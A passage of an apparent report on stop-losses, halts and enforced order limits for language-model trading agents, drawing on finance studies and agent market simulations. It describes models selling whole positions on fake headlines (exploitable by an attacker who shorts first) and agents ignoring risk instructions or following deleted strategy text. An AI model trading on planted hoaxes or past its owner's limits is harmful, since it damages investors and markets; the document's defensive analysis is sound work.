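Under a random walk, past losses don't help predict future returns, so the strategy's average return while stopped out is the same as at any other time. If that average is higher than the safe return, as investors normally expect of a risky asset, the stopping premium is negative. For a strategy that earns 5 percentage points a year more than cash, a stop that keeps the investor out 20% of the time reduces the annual return by one point before trading costs. Moving the threshold changes the time spent out but can't make the premium positive.

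A stop can raise the average return when returns trend. Suppose each period's return tends to repeat a fraction ρ of the previous period's departure from the average. Kaminski and Lo show that a sensible stop then raises the average return if ρ is at least as large as the strategy's Sharpe ratio (its return above the safe rate divided by its volatility) for the same length of period. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 is about 0.29 a month, so nearly a third of one month's departure from the average would have to carry over into the next, which is a lot. If returns tend to reverse, so that ρ is negative, a stop sells just before returns recover on average and does worse than under a random walk.

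They also consider a market that switches between a good state and a bad one. A stop can help only if the strategy earns less than the safe asset in the bad state, and only if enough of the stopped-out time falls in that state:

required share of stopped-out time = (good return − safe return) ÷ (good return − bad return)

S&P 500 futures had estimated annual returns of 22.3% in the good state and −39.0% in the bad one. With a safe return of 3%, a stop-loss raises returns only if the market is in the bad state for at least 31% of the time spent out of it.

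### What tests on past prices found

Kaminski and Lo tested their rule on daily S&P 500 futures from January 1993 to November 2011, switching to ten-year US Treasury futures when the stop triggered. Short-term stops lowered the return over a wide range of thresholds. Stops with windows of several months or more sometimes raised it, and one monthly setting increased the return by 1.5% while reducing volatility by 5%. The test assumed zero trading costs, and the 19 years included only a few long declines in which the longer-window stops could help. An agent's daily loss limit is a short-term stop, the kind that performed poorly even without trading costs.

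Lo and Remorov (2017), in *Stop-loss strategies with serial correlation, regime switching, and transaction costs*, tested stop-losses on individual US stocks with transaction costs included. Tight stops did worse than holding the stock because they caused so much trading. Some rules reduced downside risk, but only slightly. According to CXO Advisory's *Stop-losses on Stock Positions in Depth*, which summarizes their 2015 working paper, the tests covered 1964 to 2014 and used stops of up to 6% for daily signals and 14% for ten-day signals. Bid-ask spreads tended to be very wide when a stock crashed, which is when a stop has to sell. Wide ten-day stops performed about as well as holding after adjusting for risk.

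In the same tests, selling a day late worked slightly better than selling at once, and much better for tight stops, because prices tended to recover during the delay. This suggests that a person can take an hour to look into an ordinary market loss without losing much more on average. This finding doesn't apply to a loss from a trading fault, which keeps growing until somebody stops the agent.

The strongest result in favour of stops comes from momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and sell recent losers short. They do well for years and then occasionally crash. Han, Zhou and Zhu (2014), in *Taming Momentum Crashes*, ranked US stocks by their returns over six months, bought the top tenth, sold the bottom tenth short, and closed any position that moved 10% against them during the month. From 1926 to 2013 the results were:

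| Equal-weighted momentum strategy | Without stops | With 10% stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 0.99% | 1.69% |
| Monthly volatility | 6.01% | 4.58% |
| Worst month | −49.79% | −11.36% |

With more weight on larger companies, the worst month improved from −64.97% to −23.28%, which is still more than twice the stop distance.

These figures are probably too good. The data had no opening prices from July 1962 to June 1992, so the researchers assumed that every stop in that period closed its position at a loss of exactly 10%. With that period left out, the stops still raised the average monthly return from 0.89% to 1.45%. They closed about 30% of positions in a typical month. Han and colleagues argued that the strategy would survive trading costs because its return rose by about 70% while its trading rose by about 40%, but they didn't subtract the costs. Alpha Architect (2016)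 objected that the extra trading would reduce performance and that managing the short positions would add complexity.

More recent data are less encouraging. LeCompte, in *Add Position Stop-loss to SACEMS?*, applied stops to a momentum strategy that holds one to three exchange-traded funds at a time. Between February 2006 and January 2026, no threshold from 1% to 23% improved the annual return before costs, and only the 1% stop reduced the largest drawdown. Stops may have worked better for Han and colleagues because selling one stock leaves the rest of a large portfolio invested, while LeCompte's strategy holds at most three funds.

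Dai (2021) found that stops on US stocks lowered average returns but also reduced overall and downside risk, especially in falling markets. Whether the lower risk justifies the lower returns depends on the stock, the stop distance and the trading costs, and for tight stops on individual stocks it usually has not.

### What tests on trading agents add

The newest studies test stops on trading agents themselves, but their designs make it hard to isolate the stop's effect. In *Optimal Stop-Loss and Take-Profit Parameterization for Autonomous Trading Agent Swarm*, Li, Laryea and Ihlamur (2026) replayed more than 900 trades by a group of 10 to 20 cryptocurrency agents under 8,960 combinations of exit rules. The five best combinations all used a 10% stop, compared with 25% in the live system, and raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.42 to as much as 0.53.

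Li and colleagues planned to tune the rules on older trades and test them on newer ones. But the newest trades came from the opening phase of the Iran war, and the test Sharpe ratio fell as low as −5. They then shuffled all the trades before dividing them. This spread the crisis across both groups, so the final comparison doesn't show whether a stop tuned in calm conditions would work in a crisis. With thousands of combinations and only 900 trades, some would also look good by luck.

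They also recommend scaling the agents back to a quarter after two losses in a row. This trigger is easy to compute but noisy. The agents in Barton and colleagues' record won 41% of their completed trades over four days in August 2026. At that rate, if trades are independent, any two consecutive trades will both lose about 35% of the time.

Barton and colleagues found good evidence for rule-based exits in general. Of the 6,400 positions, 43% were up at least 3% at some point within 24 hours, but almost half of those closed at a loss. A mechanical bracket, which combines a stop with an order to take profits, improved the result by 0.39% per position. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the stop, since the obvious weakness was a failure to take profits. The simulated accounts also charged no slippage, which makes any rule that has to sell quickly look better than it would in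 real trading.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, put the rules in the prompt. In a pilot, three language models traded a short list of large US stocks and index funds through the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026. Wang compared the standard prompt with one that added an 8% stop-loss, a 25% cap on each stock, a preference for rising stocks, and a requirement to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain markets. The added rules raised the return by an average of 7.3 percentage points and helped in eight of nine comparisons, though the 95% interval ran from −0.7 to 14.5.

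Most of the gain came from how much stock the agents held and when. During the falling market of 2022, the rules reduced the average share of the account in stocks from 44% to 19%, which accounted for that year's entire gain. The agents' individual decisions were no better than before. In a separate test on one model, the cash rule alone reduced the largest drawdown by 9.4 points. Limiting exposure before a loss occurs may therefore provide much of the protection people hope to get from a stop.

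Luck also makes small tests hard to interpret. In Wang's main study, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A developer who runs an agent once with a stop and once without could easily see a gap of that size even if the stop never triggered.

### Capping the damage from a fault

Almost all of this evidence concerns using stops to earn more from a strategy that works. Kaminski and Lo's random-walk result depends on the strategy earning more than the safe asset on average, and an agent caught in a loop does not. Stopping the agent that loses $240 a minute on repeated round trips therefore sacrifices no risk premium.

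Their formula for a market with two states can be adapted to an agent that is either working or faulty. Suppose the working agent earns $50 an hour more than cash would, and the faulty one loses $14,400 an hour. A halt that leaves positions alone breaks even if $50 ÷ $14,450 of the halted time, about 0.35% or one hour in 290, falls during a real fault. In practice, the owner would stop taking alarms seriously long before false ones became that common, so the practical limit on false alarms is stricter.

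Trading costs matter more if the trigger sells the position. For the example account, fully invested in a stock with 2% daily volatility, chance alone would trigger a 3% stop on about 34 days a year and a 5% stop on about three. On average, each false stop costs roughly what the agent pays to sell 20,000 shares and buy them back, which is $400 with a two-cent gap between the buying and selling prices. The $30,000 loss isn't part of that average cost, because a driftless price is as likely to recover as to fall further. False stops would therefore cost about $12,000 a year more with the 3% stop than with the 5% stop.

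But the wider stop adds $20,000 to the loss each time a real fault continues until the stop triggers. On these figures, the 3% stop is cheaper only if such faults happen more than about once every 20 months. Position and order-rate limits should catch many faults sooner, which strengthens the case for the wider stop.

Some evidence suggests that stops cap losses. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* reports that 97.5% of the total amount lost stayed within the stops declared when the positions opened. Only 1.5% of losing trades lost more than 1.5 times the declared amount. The agents were following their rules, so the result shows that the stops usually held in ordinary trading, not that they would contain a serious malfunction. Wang and Saxena simulated something closer to that case, a market in which hundreds of agents sell after one fake headline.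 Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes.

### A warning level and a hard level

A single trigger level has to be low enough to bring in a person early but high enough not to stop a sound agent every week. Using two levels removes much of this conflict. At the warning level, the system alerts a person while the agent keeps trading. At the hard level, the system stops the agent without waiting for anyone.

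Suppose the owner of the example account will not accept a loss of more than $30,000 in a day, and the stock has 2% daily volatility. If the agent can invest the whole $1 million, a 3% fall reaches the limit, and chance alone will cause that on 13% of days. Reducing the position cap from 20,000 to 12,000 shares, worth $600,000, means the stock has to fall 5% before the account loses $30,000. The false-stop rate drops to 1.2% with the same loss limit, but the agent can invest less when it is right.

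A warning at $20,000 corresponds to a 3.3% fall, which will happen by chance on about 24 days a year. After about one warning in eight, the price will fall to the hard level the same day. If price changes have fat tails, the hard level would trigger on about six days a year instead of three.

The gap between the two levels has to leave time for a person to respond. In the 17-minute response from the last section, detection took five minutes and everything after it took 12. If a program updates the loss every second, the warning replaces the five minutes of detection. The $10,000 gap between the warning and the automatic trigger then gives a person time to stop any fault that loses less than about $833 a minute. Setting the warning at a $10,000 loss instead would raise that limit to about $1,667 a minute, but the warning would go off by chance on two days in five, and the owner would soon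 learn to ignore it.

A full set of triggers for this account might look like this. The levels are hypothetical, and the last three assume the agent normally sends at most two orders in five minutes and has two live price feeds.

| Measure | Warning level | Hard level |
|---|---|---|
| Loss since the start of the day | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Fall from the account's peak | 6% | 10% |
| Position | 10,000 shares | 12,000 shares |
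| Orders in five minutes | 6 | 10 |
| Age of the latest price | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Gap between two price sources | 0.5% | 2% |

The order-rate limit can be tight because a working agent has no reason to come near it. The loss limits should be looser because market movements often reach them. Even the 10% fall from the peak would happen by chance in about one in eight 20-day periods if the agent stayed at its position cap throughout. If the two price sources disagree, any loss calculated from them is unreliable, so the data trigger should block new orders and suspend any automatic sale until someone has checked the price.

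Reaching the warning level should halt the agent automatically while the owner is asleep, and during the day if nobody responds to the warning within 12 minutes.

The owner also has to recalculate the levels when volatility changes. If the stock's daily volatility doubles to 4%, a 12,000-share position will hit the $30,000 limit by chance on 21% of days. Halving the cap to 6,000 shares brings that figure back to 1.2% without allowing a larger loss. The agents that Barton and colleagues recorded tended to take larger positions in more volatile markets, so the cap has to adjust automatically.

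## Choosing what the stop does: block orders, hold the position or sell

When a trigger fires, the system can block the offending order and let the agent carry on, halt the agent and keep its position, or sell the position. Blocking is enough for a single oversized order, but choosing between holding and selling is harder.

If the example account is at its new position cap, with 12,000 shares bought at $50, it reaches its $30,000 loss limit when the stock falls to $47.50. Selling then limits the loss to about $30,000 only if buyers will take all 12,000 shares at about $47.50, and stops often fire when buyers have disappeared.

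### What a stop-loss order promises

The stop price determines when selling starts, but the sale price depends on what buyers are offering at that moment. The common stop-loss order, also called a stop-market order, sells at whatever price is available, while a stop-limit order sells only at or above a set minimum.

Suppose the account sets its stop at $47.50 and, for the stop-limit version, a minimum of $47.00:

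| What the stock does | Loss with stop-market | Loss with stop-limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts down through $47.50 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Opens at $47.20 after bad news | $33,600 | $33,600 |
| Opens at $45, then recovers to $48 | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| Opens at $45, then falls to $40 | $60,000 | $120,000, still unsold |

The last three rows involve a price gap, a jump with no trades at the prices in between. Moving the stop closer to $50 doesn't remove this risk, because the price can jump over any stop.

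An ordinary stop-loss order is free because it doesn't guarantee a price. To get a guaranteed price, the account owner has to pay someone else to bear the risk of a gap. A put option does this by giving its holder the right to sell at a set price until a set date. For a stock with 2% daily volatility, a one-month option to sell at $47.50 is worth about 80 cents a share under the standard Black–Scholes formula, ignoring interest. Covering 12,000 shares would cost roughly $9,700 a month, nearly a third of the loss limit.

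### The Swiss franc on 15 January 2015

From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. On the morning of 15 January 2015, it dropped the policy without warning in a statement titled *Swiss National Bank discontinues minimum exchange rate and lowers interest rate to −0.75%*. Within minutes the euro fell from just above 1.20 francs to below 0.90, and it ended the day near 1.00. Trading platforms reported different lowest prices because there were so few buyers and sellers.

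A hypothetical customer held €100,000 bought at 1.2010 francs, with a stop-market order at 1.1990, just under the floor. The planned loss was 200 francs. If the broker found its first buyer at 1.05, the customer lost 15,100 francs, more than six times a 2% deposit of about 2,400 francs. A stop-limit order with a minimum price of 1.1950 would have stayed unfilled, and the loss would have been about 20,000 francs by the end of the day.

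Some customers have ended up owing their brokers money. The broker FXCM announced that its customers owed it about $225 million, and Alpari's UK business became insolvent.

Algorithmic trading seems to have made the market for francs worse. *Judgement Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used trading records that distinguished algorithms from people. It found that algorithms withdrew their offers to trade francs and added volatility that carried no information, while human traders did the opposite.

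Halting and holding the position wouldn't have saved the customer either. The euro did not get back to 1.20 francs until April 2018, and the broker would have closed a position with so little money behind it long before then. The only dependable protections were taking a smaller position at the start or buying an option.

### How one stop triggers another

In the franc's case, the news caused the jump. Stops can also make a fall worse by themselves, because each one adds a sale when the price is already dropping. Suppose every one-cent fall triggers stops whose sales push the price down by a further r cents. The total fall is then:

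total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the stops double the initial fall, and if r is 0.9, they multiply it by ten. At 1 or above, the price keeps falling until the stops run out or new buyers arrive. r rises when many stops are set at similar prices, or when buyers are scarce and each sale moves the price further.

*Currency Orders and Exchange Rate Dynamics* (Osler, 2003) examined individual customer orders at a large bank and found that stop-loss orders clustered just beyond round numbers. *Stop-loss orders and price cascades in currency markets* (Osler, 2005) found that exchange rates moved unusually fast when they reached those clusters. The effect was larger and lasted longer than at clusters of take-profit orders, which trade against the price movement instead of with it. This evidence is indirect because it matches price movements to the places where stops usually cluster,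 but it fits the mechanism well.

Some exchanges try to interrupt such a cascade. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes one attempt. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund began selling about $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. It had 75,000 to sell. Its algorithm aimed for sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders passed contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The contract's price fell more than 5% between 2:41 and 2:45:27.

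One second later, the exchange's Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds. This safeguard acts when stops about to execute would move the price outside a set range. Selling pressure eased and buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, although the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

This is only one event, and buyers might have come back anyway. The pause also covered only the futures. In individual stocks and funds, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from their 2:40 values, some at a penny. A stop-market order that triggered in those minutes could have been filled at almost any price.

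US exchanges now pause trading in single stocks under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). For large stocks during most of the day, the rule blocks trades at prices more than 5% from the average of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. A separate safeguard pauses the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%.

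### How three language models react to a shock

A stop-loss order starts selling at a set price, but a language-model agent may sell at any time, based on anything in its data. Wang and Saxena therefore measured how three models trade before simulating a market full of agents.

The three models were gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each was given 108 market snapshots, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold. Each snapshot showed recent prices and a position of 300 shares, either just bought or already down 3%. Half the snapshots also included an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts. In further tests, the models read four hoaxes that had moved real markets.

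| Situation | Luna sells | DeepSeek sells | Gemini sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake SEC headline | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the hacked Associated Press account, 2013 | Rarely | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of a Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Rarely | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| No headline, price down 6%, position already losing | 0% | 89% | 33% at most |

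When the models sold on the fake SEC headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna was more careful with the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, holding in 318 of 324 decisions, nearly always because the item needed confirmation.

Gemini's result for the tweet depends on Wang and Saxena having replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. It had apparently memorized the event, which would not help it detect a new hoax.

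Changing the prompt made little difference to how Luna and DeepSeek responded to bad news. They also sold in most cases when the headline reported a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation, and when the prompt imitated a team of analysts with a risk manager. Without a headline, the team-style prompt led to a sale in only four or five of 27 cases.

### Up to 800 agents and three shocks

In the simulation, one stock worth exactly $100 trades for an hour. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares a second for every dollar of difference. In calm conditions, each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, and this effect grows up to fivefold as volatility rises.

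Up to 800 agents hold 300 shares each. Each agent decides every 240 seconds, with the probabilities measured for one of the three models, and sells its whole position in a single order. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times, with one of three shocks at minute ten:

- A fake headline lowers the price by 0.1% if there are no agents.
- A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers it by 2.6%.
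- A crash from outside, in which someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, lowers it by 9.2%.

The last two figures follow from the value traders' behaviour. The ten-minute program sells 200 shares a second, so the price has to fall about $2.50 before value traders buy that many. The outside crash involves 733 shares a second, so the price has to fall about $9.20.

Four hundred agents together hold 120,000 shares, as many as the ten-minute program sells, but they can sell them all in one four-minute cycle, at 500 shares a second. After the fake headline, the price fell 9.6% on average when the agents followed DeepSeek's decisions. With 100 such agents, 2% of runs had a flash crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a fall of at least 5%. The figure was 92% with 200 agents and 100% with 300.

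The selling hurt the agents' own investors, who with 400 agents ended 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares. In one run the price dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes. An attacker who had sold the stock short before posting the headline would have profited from those sales without breaking into any of the agents.

The models differed more when there was no headline. DeepSeek tends to sell a losing position as the price falls, so 300 DeepSeek agents turned the ten-minute program into a flash crash in 94% of runs. It took 800 Gemini agents to cause a crash in 92% of runs, partly because Gemini also buys when prices dip. Luna agents made no difference because they don't trade on price alone.

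DeepSeek agents deepened the outside crash from 9.2% to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. Each probability came from only nine answers, so Wang and Saxena resampled the answers to see how much the results depended on chance. With 400 agents, most of the resampled falls were between 15.8% and 18.1%.

Faster agents made the outside crash worse. It reached 35.9% when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds. They sold into the fall sooner, before the value traders could absorb earlier sales.

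### Which controls stopped the crash

The simulation tested three controls. A price-triggered halt blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within one minute, without waiting for a language model. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and halt any agent that has lost more than 3% of a full position. A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it.

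This table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. The last row adds the LULD exchange pause instead.

| Control | Fake headline | Ten-minute program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Price-triggered halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
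| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The price-triggered halt is the most useful single control because it works whatever the reason for the selling. The source check doesn't help when agents react to prices, and it can miss a hoax if a second outlet copies the first. A check of the publisher alone would probably have passed all four real hoaxes, which came through a press-release service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts.

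Hard limits act later. After the fake headline, many agents sold before any of them had lost 3%. With hard limits in place, 6% of runs with 400 agents still crashed.

The effect of a hard limit depends heavily on what it does at 3%. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss order at the same threshold, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds, and those agents' sales triggered still more. If all 400 agents sold at once, their 120,000 shares would lower the price of a $100 stock by $48, even before volatility increased the effect of each sale.

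Adding the price-triggered halt didn't fix this, because the stop-loss orders ran at the broker and bypassed it. The outside crash became a collapse in all 150 runs. A halt that leaves everyone's stop-loss orders active can therefore fail when many accounts hold the same stock.

The exchange pause is not a reliable way to stop an agent. It didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes and the average price at the centre of the band fell too. If a price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its five-minute average has fallen to $96.80, which puts the lower edge of the band at $91.96, just below the price. In the outside crash, trading paused twice per run on average, but the agents' orders waited in a queue and still deepened the fall.

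### The price of false halts

The price-triggered halt fires when the price falls by three standard deviations, as measured in a calm market. In the simulation, that is a drop of roughly 0.2% within a minute. One agent selling 300 shares lowers the price by 0.12%, so two such sales close together can trigger the halt when nothing is wrong.

In a calm hour with 400 agents, Wang and Saxena counted these false halts:

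| Model | At three standard deviations | At five |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | None, because it doesn't trade | None |
| DeepSeek | 0.6 an hour | 0.2 an hour |
| Gemini | 2.4 an hour | 1.5 an hour |

Each halt lasts ten minutes, so at the tighter setting DeepSeek agents would be halted for about six minutes of every hour and Gemini agents for about 24. Over a US trading day of six and a half hours, DeepSeek agents would have about four halts and Gemini agents about 16. Nobody will properly investigate 16 false alarms a day, so these short halts should end automatically, while a halt at the loss limit should last until a person ends it.

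The looser setting seems the better starting point. Together with the hard limits, it kept the fall in every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents. Real stocks have their own news, and their volatility is much less regular than the simulated stock's, so a designer would have to measure the false-halt rate again for each market.

### When holding is the larger risk

Wang and Saxena conclude that when many agents hold the same stock, a loss limit should halt an agent instead of selling its shares. Their case is strong for that situation, but the simulated market favours holding in several ways.

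The simulation's most important limitation is that its prices mostly recover. The stock's value stays at $100, and value traders steadily push the price back there, so anyone who sells during a crash sells for less than the stock is worth. In a separate test, Wang and Saxena cut the value itself by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. With the halt and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value and stayed there. But a company heading for bankruptcy can lose 8% today and another 30% next week, and a halted account still holding the stock would take both losses.

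The market is also thin. Selling about $12 million of stock over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6%, which wouldn't happen in a very large company's shares. In a market five times deeper, crashing the price in every run took 1,500 agents. That is only about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and react to the same headline in the same way.

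The simulated agents are more alike than real ones would be. When each agent had its own decision cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of headline runs, down from 100%, but 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into two or four orders also helped when there were fewer agents, but with 400 the market crashed in every run again.

Giving the agents different investor personalities reduced crashes among 200 DeepSeek agents to 4% of runs, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time. It also made Luna, which had previously ignored price changes, sell into falling prices when it was a momentum trader. Variety therefore raises the number of agents needed for a crash but can't be relied on to prevent one.

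The stop-loss result is probably the most exaggerated estimate of the danger. Every agent had the same 3% threshold, and a real exchange would probably pause trading during a fall of more than half. Osler's evidence suggests that real stops also cluster, but less tightly.

What suits one owner also conflicts with what suits everyone. The example account can sell 12,000 shares of a heavily traded stock while hardly moving the price. With a two-cent gap between the buying and selling prices, selling costs about $120. If the account holds the shares overnight, it will lose more than a further $19,000 about one day in 20. An owner acting alone may reasonably sell, and in a crash would prefer to sell before everyone else does. But selling does damage when hundreds of owners set up the same rule, so brokers and regulators have more reason than any single customer to insist on halts.

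**Borrowed money.** None of the simulated agents borrowed, so no broker could force them to sell. Suppose an account with $1 million borrows $4 million and buys $5 million of stock. A 3% fall costs it $150,000. If the stop then holds the position, the account has $850,000 of its own money in $4.85 million of stock. If the broker requires the account's own money to cover at least 10% of the position, a further fall of 8.4% leads to a forced sale at a time the broker chooses.

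The owner can instead sell enough to make the rest safe to hold. If E is the account's own money, x is the further fall it should survive, and m is the broker's minimum share, then:

largest position to keep = E ÷ (x + m × (1 − x))

The account can survive another 20% fall if it keeps no more than $850,000 ÷ 0.28, or about $3.04 million, in stock. It therefore has to sell about $1.81 million, 37% of its position. Selling that part in small pieces with a minimum price does less damage than selling it in a single market order. The fund's algorithm in 2010 also sold in pieces, but it had no minimum price, so it kept selling as the market fell.

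**Options that the agent has sold.** Options can make a halt dangerous, and Robinhood said in July that all its US customers could let an agent trade them. Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that sells a put with a strike price of $100 and buys another at $95 as protection, collecting $1 a share. It can lose at most $400 on one contract, but without the second put it can lose $9,900.

A halt could cause that difference if the agent has sold the first put and its order to buy the second is still open, because cancelling all open orders would leave the account without protection. The agent should send both parts as one order where the broker allows it. Otherwise, the halt should let protective orders through.

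The possible loss on an uncovered call is unlimited because the stock price has no ceiling. In 2018, natural gas prices jumped 18%, and a fund that had sold uncovered options on natural gas told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more. Halting the fund's trading after the jump would have left those option positions open.

Options also continue to expire during a halt, and their expiry may leave the account with a new, unplanned position. In July 2026, options expiring the same day accounted for 66.2% of trading volume in S&P 500 index options.

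### Matching the action to the position

In every case below, the stop halts the agent immediately so it can't add to the problem. The next step depends on what the account holds.

| Position | Main danger after a halt | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought with cash | The price keeps falling | Hold until a person decides |
| Cash holding in a thinly traded stock | The account's own sales push the price down | Hold, then sell slowly with limit orders if needed |
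| Shares bought with borrowed money | The broker forces a sale | Sell enough to survive a further large fall |
| Shares sold short | The price rises without limit | Buy back some or all, or buy a call option as a cap |
| Options the agent has bought | They expire or lose value while nobody acts | Hold, and alert a person well before expiry |
| Options sold without protection | The loss grows far beyond the money received | Buy protection or close the position |
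| Two positions that offset each other | Selling only one leaves the other exposed | Keep both, or close both together |
| A position that a fault built up | The account bears a risk nobody chose | Check the holdings, then sell in small pieces |
| Any position with doubtful price data | A false price triggers a real sale | Sell nothing until a second source confirms the price |

The system needs to identify which row applies before anything goes wrong. If it can't, a halt with an urgent alert is the better default for an account that only holds shares bought with cash. It is a poor default for an account that borrows or sells options, because the account can lose more than it holds. Such an account should keep its positions small enough that it can survive until someone responds.

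### A halt for the whole market

A single owner can't prevent a crash that thousands of other agents cause. Breeden raised the idea of a market-wide guardrail against faulty models, but only as an open question. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate how agents' design affects herding, the tendency to trade in the same direction at once. Breeden suggested this work could also explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals.

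The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said on 1 April that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risk could rise rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). The warnings were more specific by November. In committee member Jonathan Hall's view, trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Business Quarter reported that the committee's assessment that month examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information.

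The simulated market offers some support for halting all the agents at once. Its price-triggered rule froze all 400 agents on the same signal while value traders kept buying. A market-wide pause would stop those buyers too, so the simulation supports halting the agents more than halting the market. Because every agent in those runs had the same control, the simulation doesn't show how well the halt works if only half the brokers adopt it.

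Stopping only the agents would require brokers to identify which orders come from them. Dedicated agent accounts, like those at Robinhood, make this easier. If the fault lay in one model, brokers would also need to know which agents used it. Someone would then have to choose a trigger that responds to a four-minute sell-off without halting thousands of working agents several times a day, and decide how to restart the agents without releasing all their orders at once.

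## Keeping the limits outside the model

A limit protects an account only if the agent can't trade past it. The owner of the example account wants the agent to hold no more than 12,000 shares, and can set that cap in three ways.

The easiest way to limit a trading agent is to put the limit in the language model's instructions. This works only if the model keeps track of the limit and its current holdings, and complies on every trade. Another way is to give the model a form with a field for the limit, such as a stop price, and have ordinary code carry out whatever the model enters. The code is dependable, but the model still sets the level. The strictest way is for a separate program, or the broker, to check every order against a limit that the model can't change. If the cap is 12,000 shares, this check blocks any purchase that would exceed it, whatever the model's reasons for buying.

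The cash rule described earlier was a prompt instruction, and it reduced drawdowns. But Barton and colleagues found that an instruction about risk can fail to reduce it. They told agents to work out, before each trade, how far the price could move against them before a forced liquidation. The agents stated that distance in 45% of the decisions that opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated it. Positions with a stated distance ended in forced liquidation more often (5.8% versus 1.2%), probably because agents tended to state it when they were trading aggressively.

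An agent can also keep following instructions after they are deleted. One agent in the same fleet ran 31 of its 32 positions under deleted strategy text, and cited that text three weeks later. An owner who tightens a limit in the prompt can't be sure the agent has dropped the old one.

BestHub's *Can LLMs Trade Crypto Profitably?* reproduces a completed order form from Alpha Arena, a contest in late 2025 in which six language models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin with 20 times leverage, entered a stop at $106,361 and gave its risk as $997. From those numbers, the purchase price works out to about $107,970 and the position to roughly $67,000. If Claude had entered a stop at $104,000, the planned loss would have been about $2,460, and the form would still have been complete. A designer can keep the form and add a limit by rejecting any order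 whose planned loss exceeds, say, $500.

### Checking the order before it leaves

The natural place for an enforced limit is between the model's decision and the broker's order system, which Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, call the order boundary. The reasoning behind a trade may be long and hard to judge, but the order itself is short and exact, so a program can calculate what it puts at risk. The check runs in five steps:

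1. Read the account's positions and open orders from the broker, because the model's own record may be wrong or out of date.
2. Add the new order, and assume that every open order that increases the risk will also go through.
3. Compute the largest position or worst loss that could result.
4. Compare it with the cap, which sits where the agent has no permission to edit it.
5. Pass the order or block it. If the broker's data doesn't arrive, block it.

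Suppose the example account holds 9,000 shares and has an open order to buy 2,000 more when the agent sends another buy order for 2,000. The total could reach 13,000, so the check blocks the new order. A check that ignored open orders would count only 11,000 shares and allow the new order.

For shares, the cap has to be a number of shares or a loss after an assumed fall in price. A check based on the worst case, a price of zero, would block almost every purchase, because 12,000 shares would lose $600,000. The owner can instead assume the 5% fall used to set the 12,000-share cap.

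For options on one stock with one expiry date, the worst loss at expiry is easy to compute exactly. Between any two neighbouring strike prices, the profit changes in a straight line as the stock price changes. The program therefore needs to test only a stock price of zero, each strike price, and the direction of the line above the highest strike:

change in profit for each $1 rise = shares held + 100 × (calls held − calls sold)

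A call is the right to buy 100 shares at the strike price. If the result is negative, the loss grows without limit as the stock rises, so the check should block the order whatever the cap is.

The $100 put that the agent sold in the last section and the $95 put that it bought form a bull put spread, which collects a net $1 a share, or $100 for one contract. If the stock finishes at $95 or below, the agent has to pay the $5 difference between the strikes and keeps the $1:

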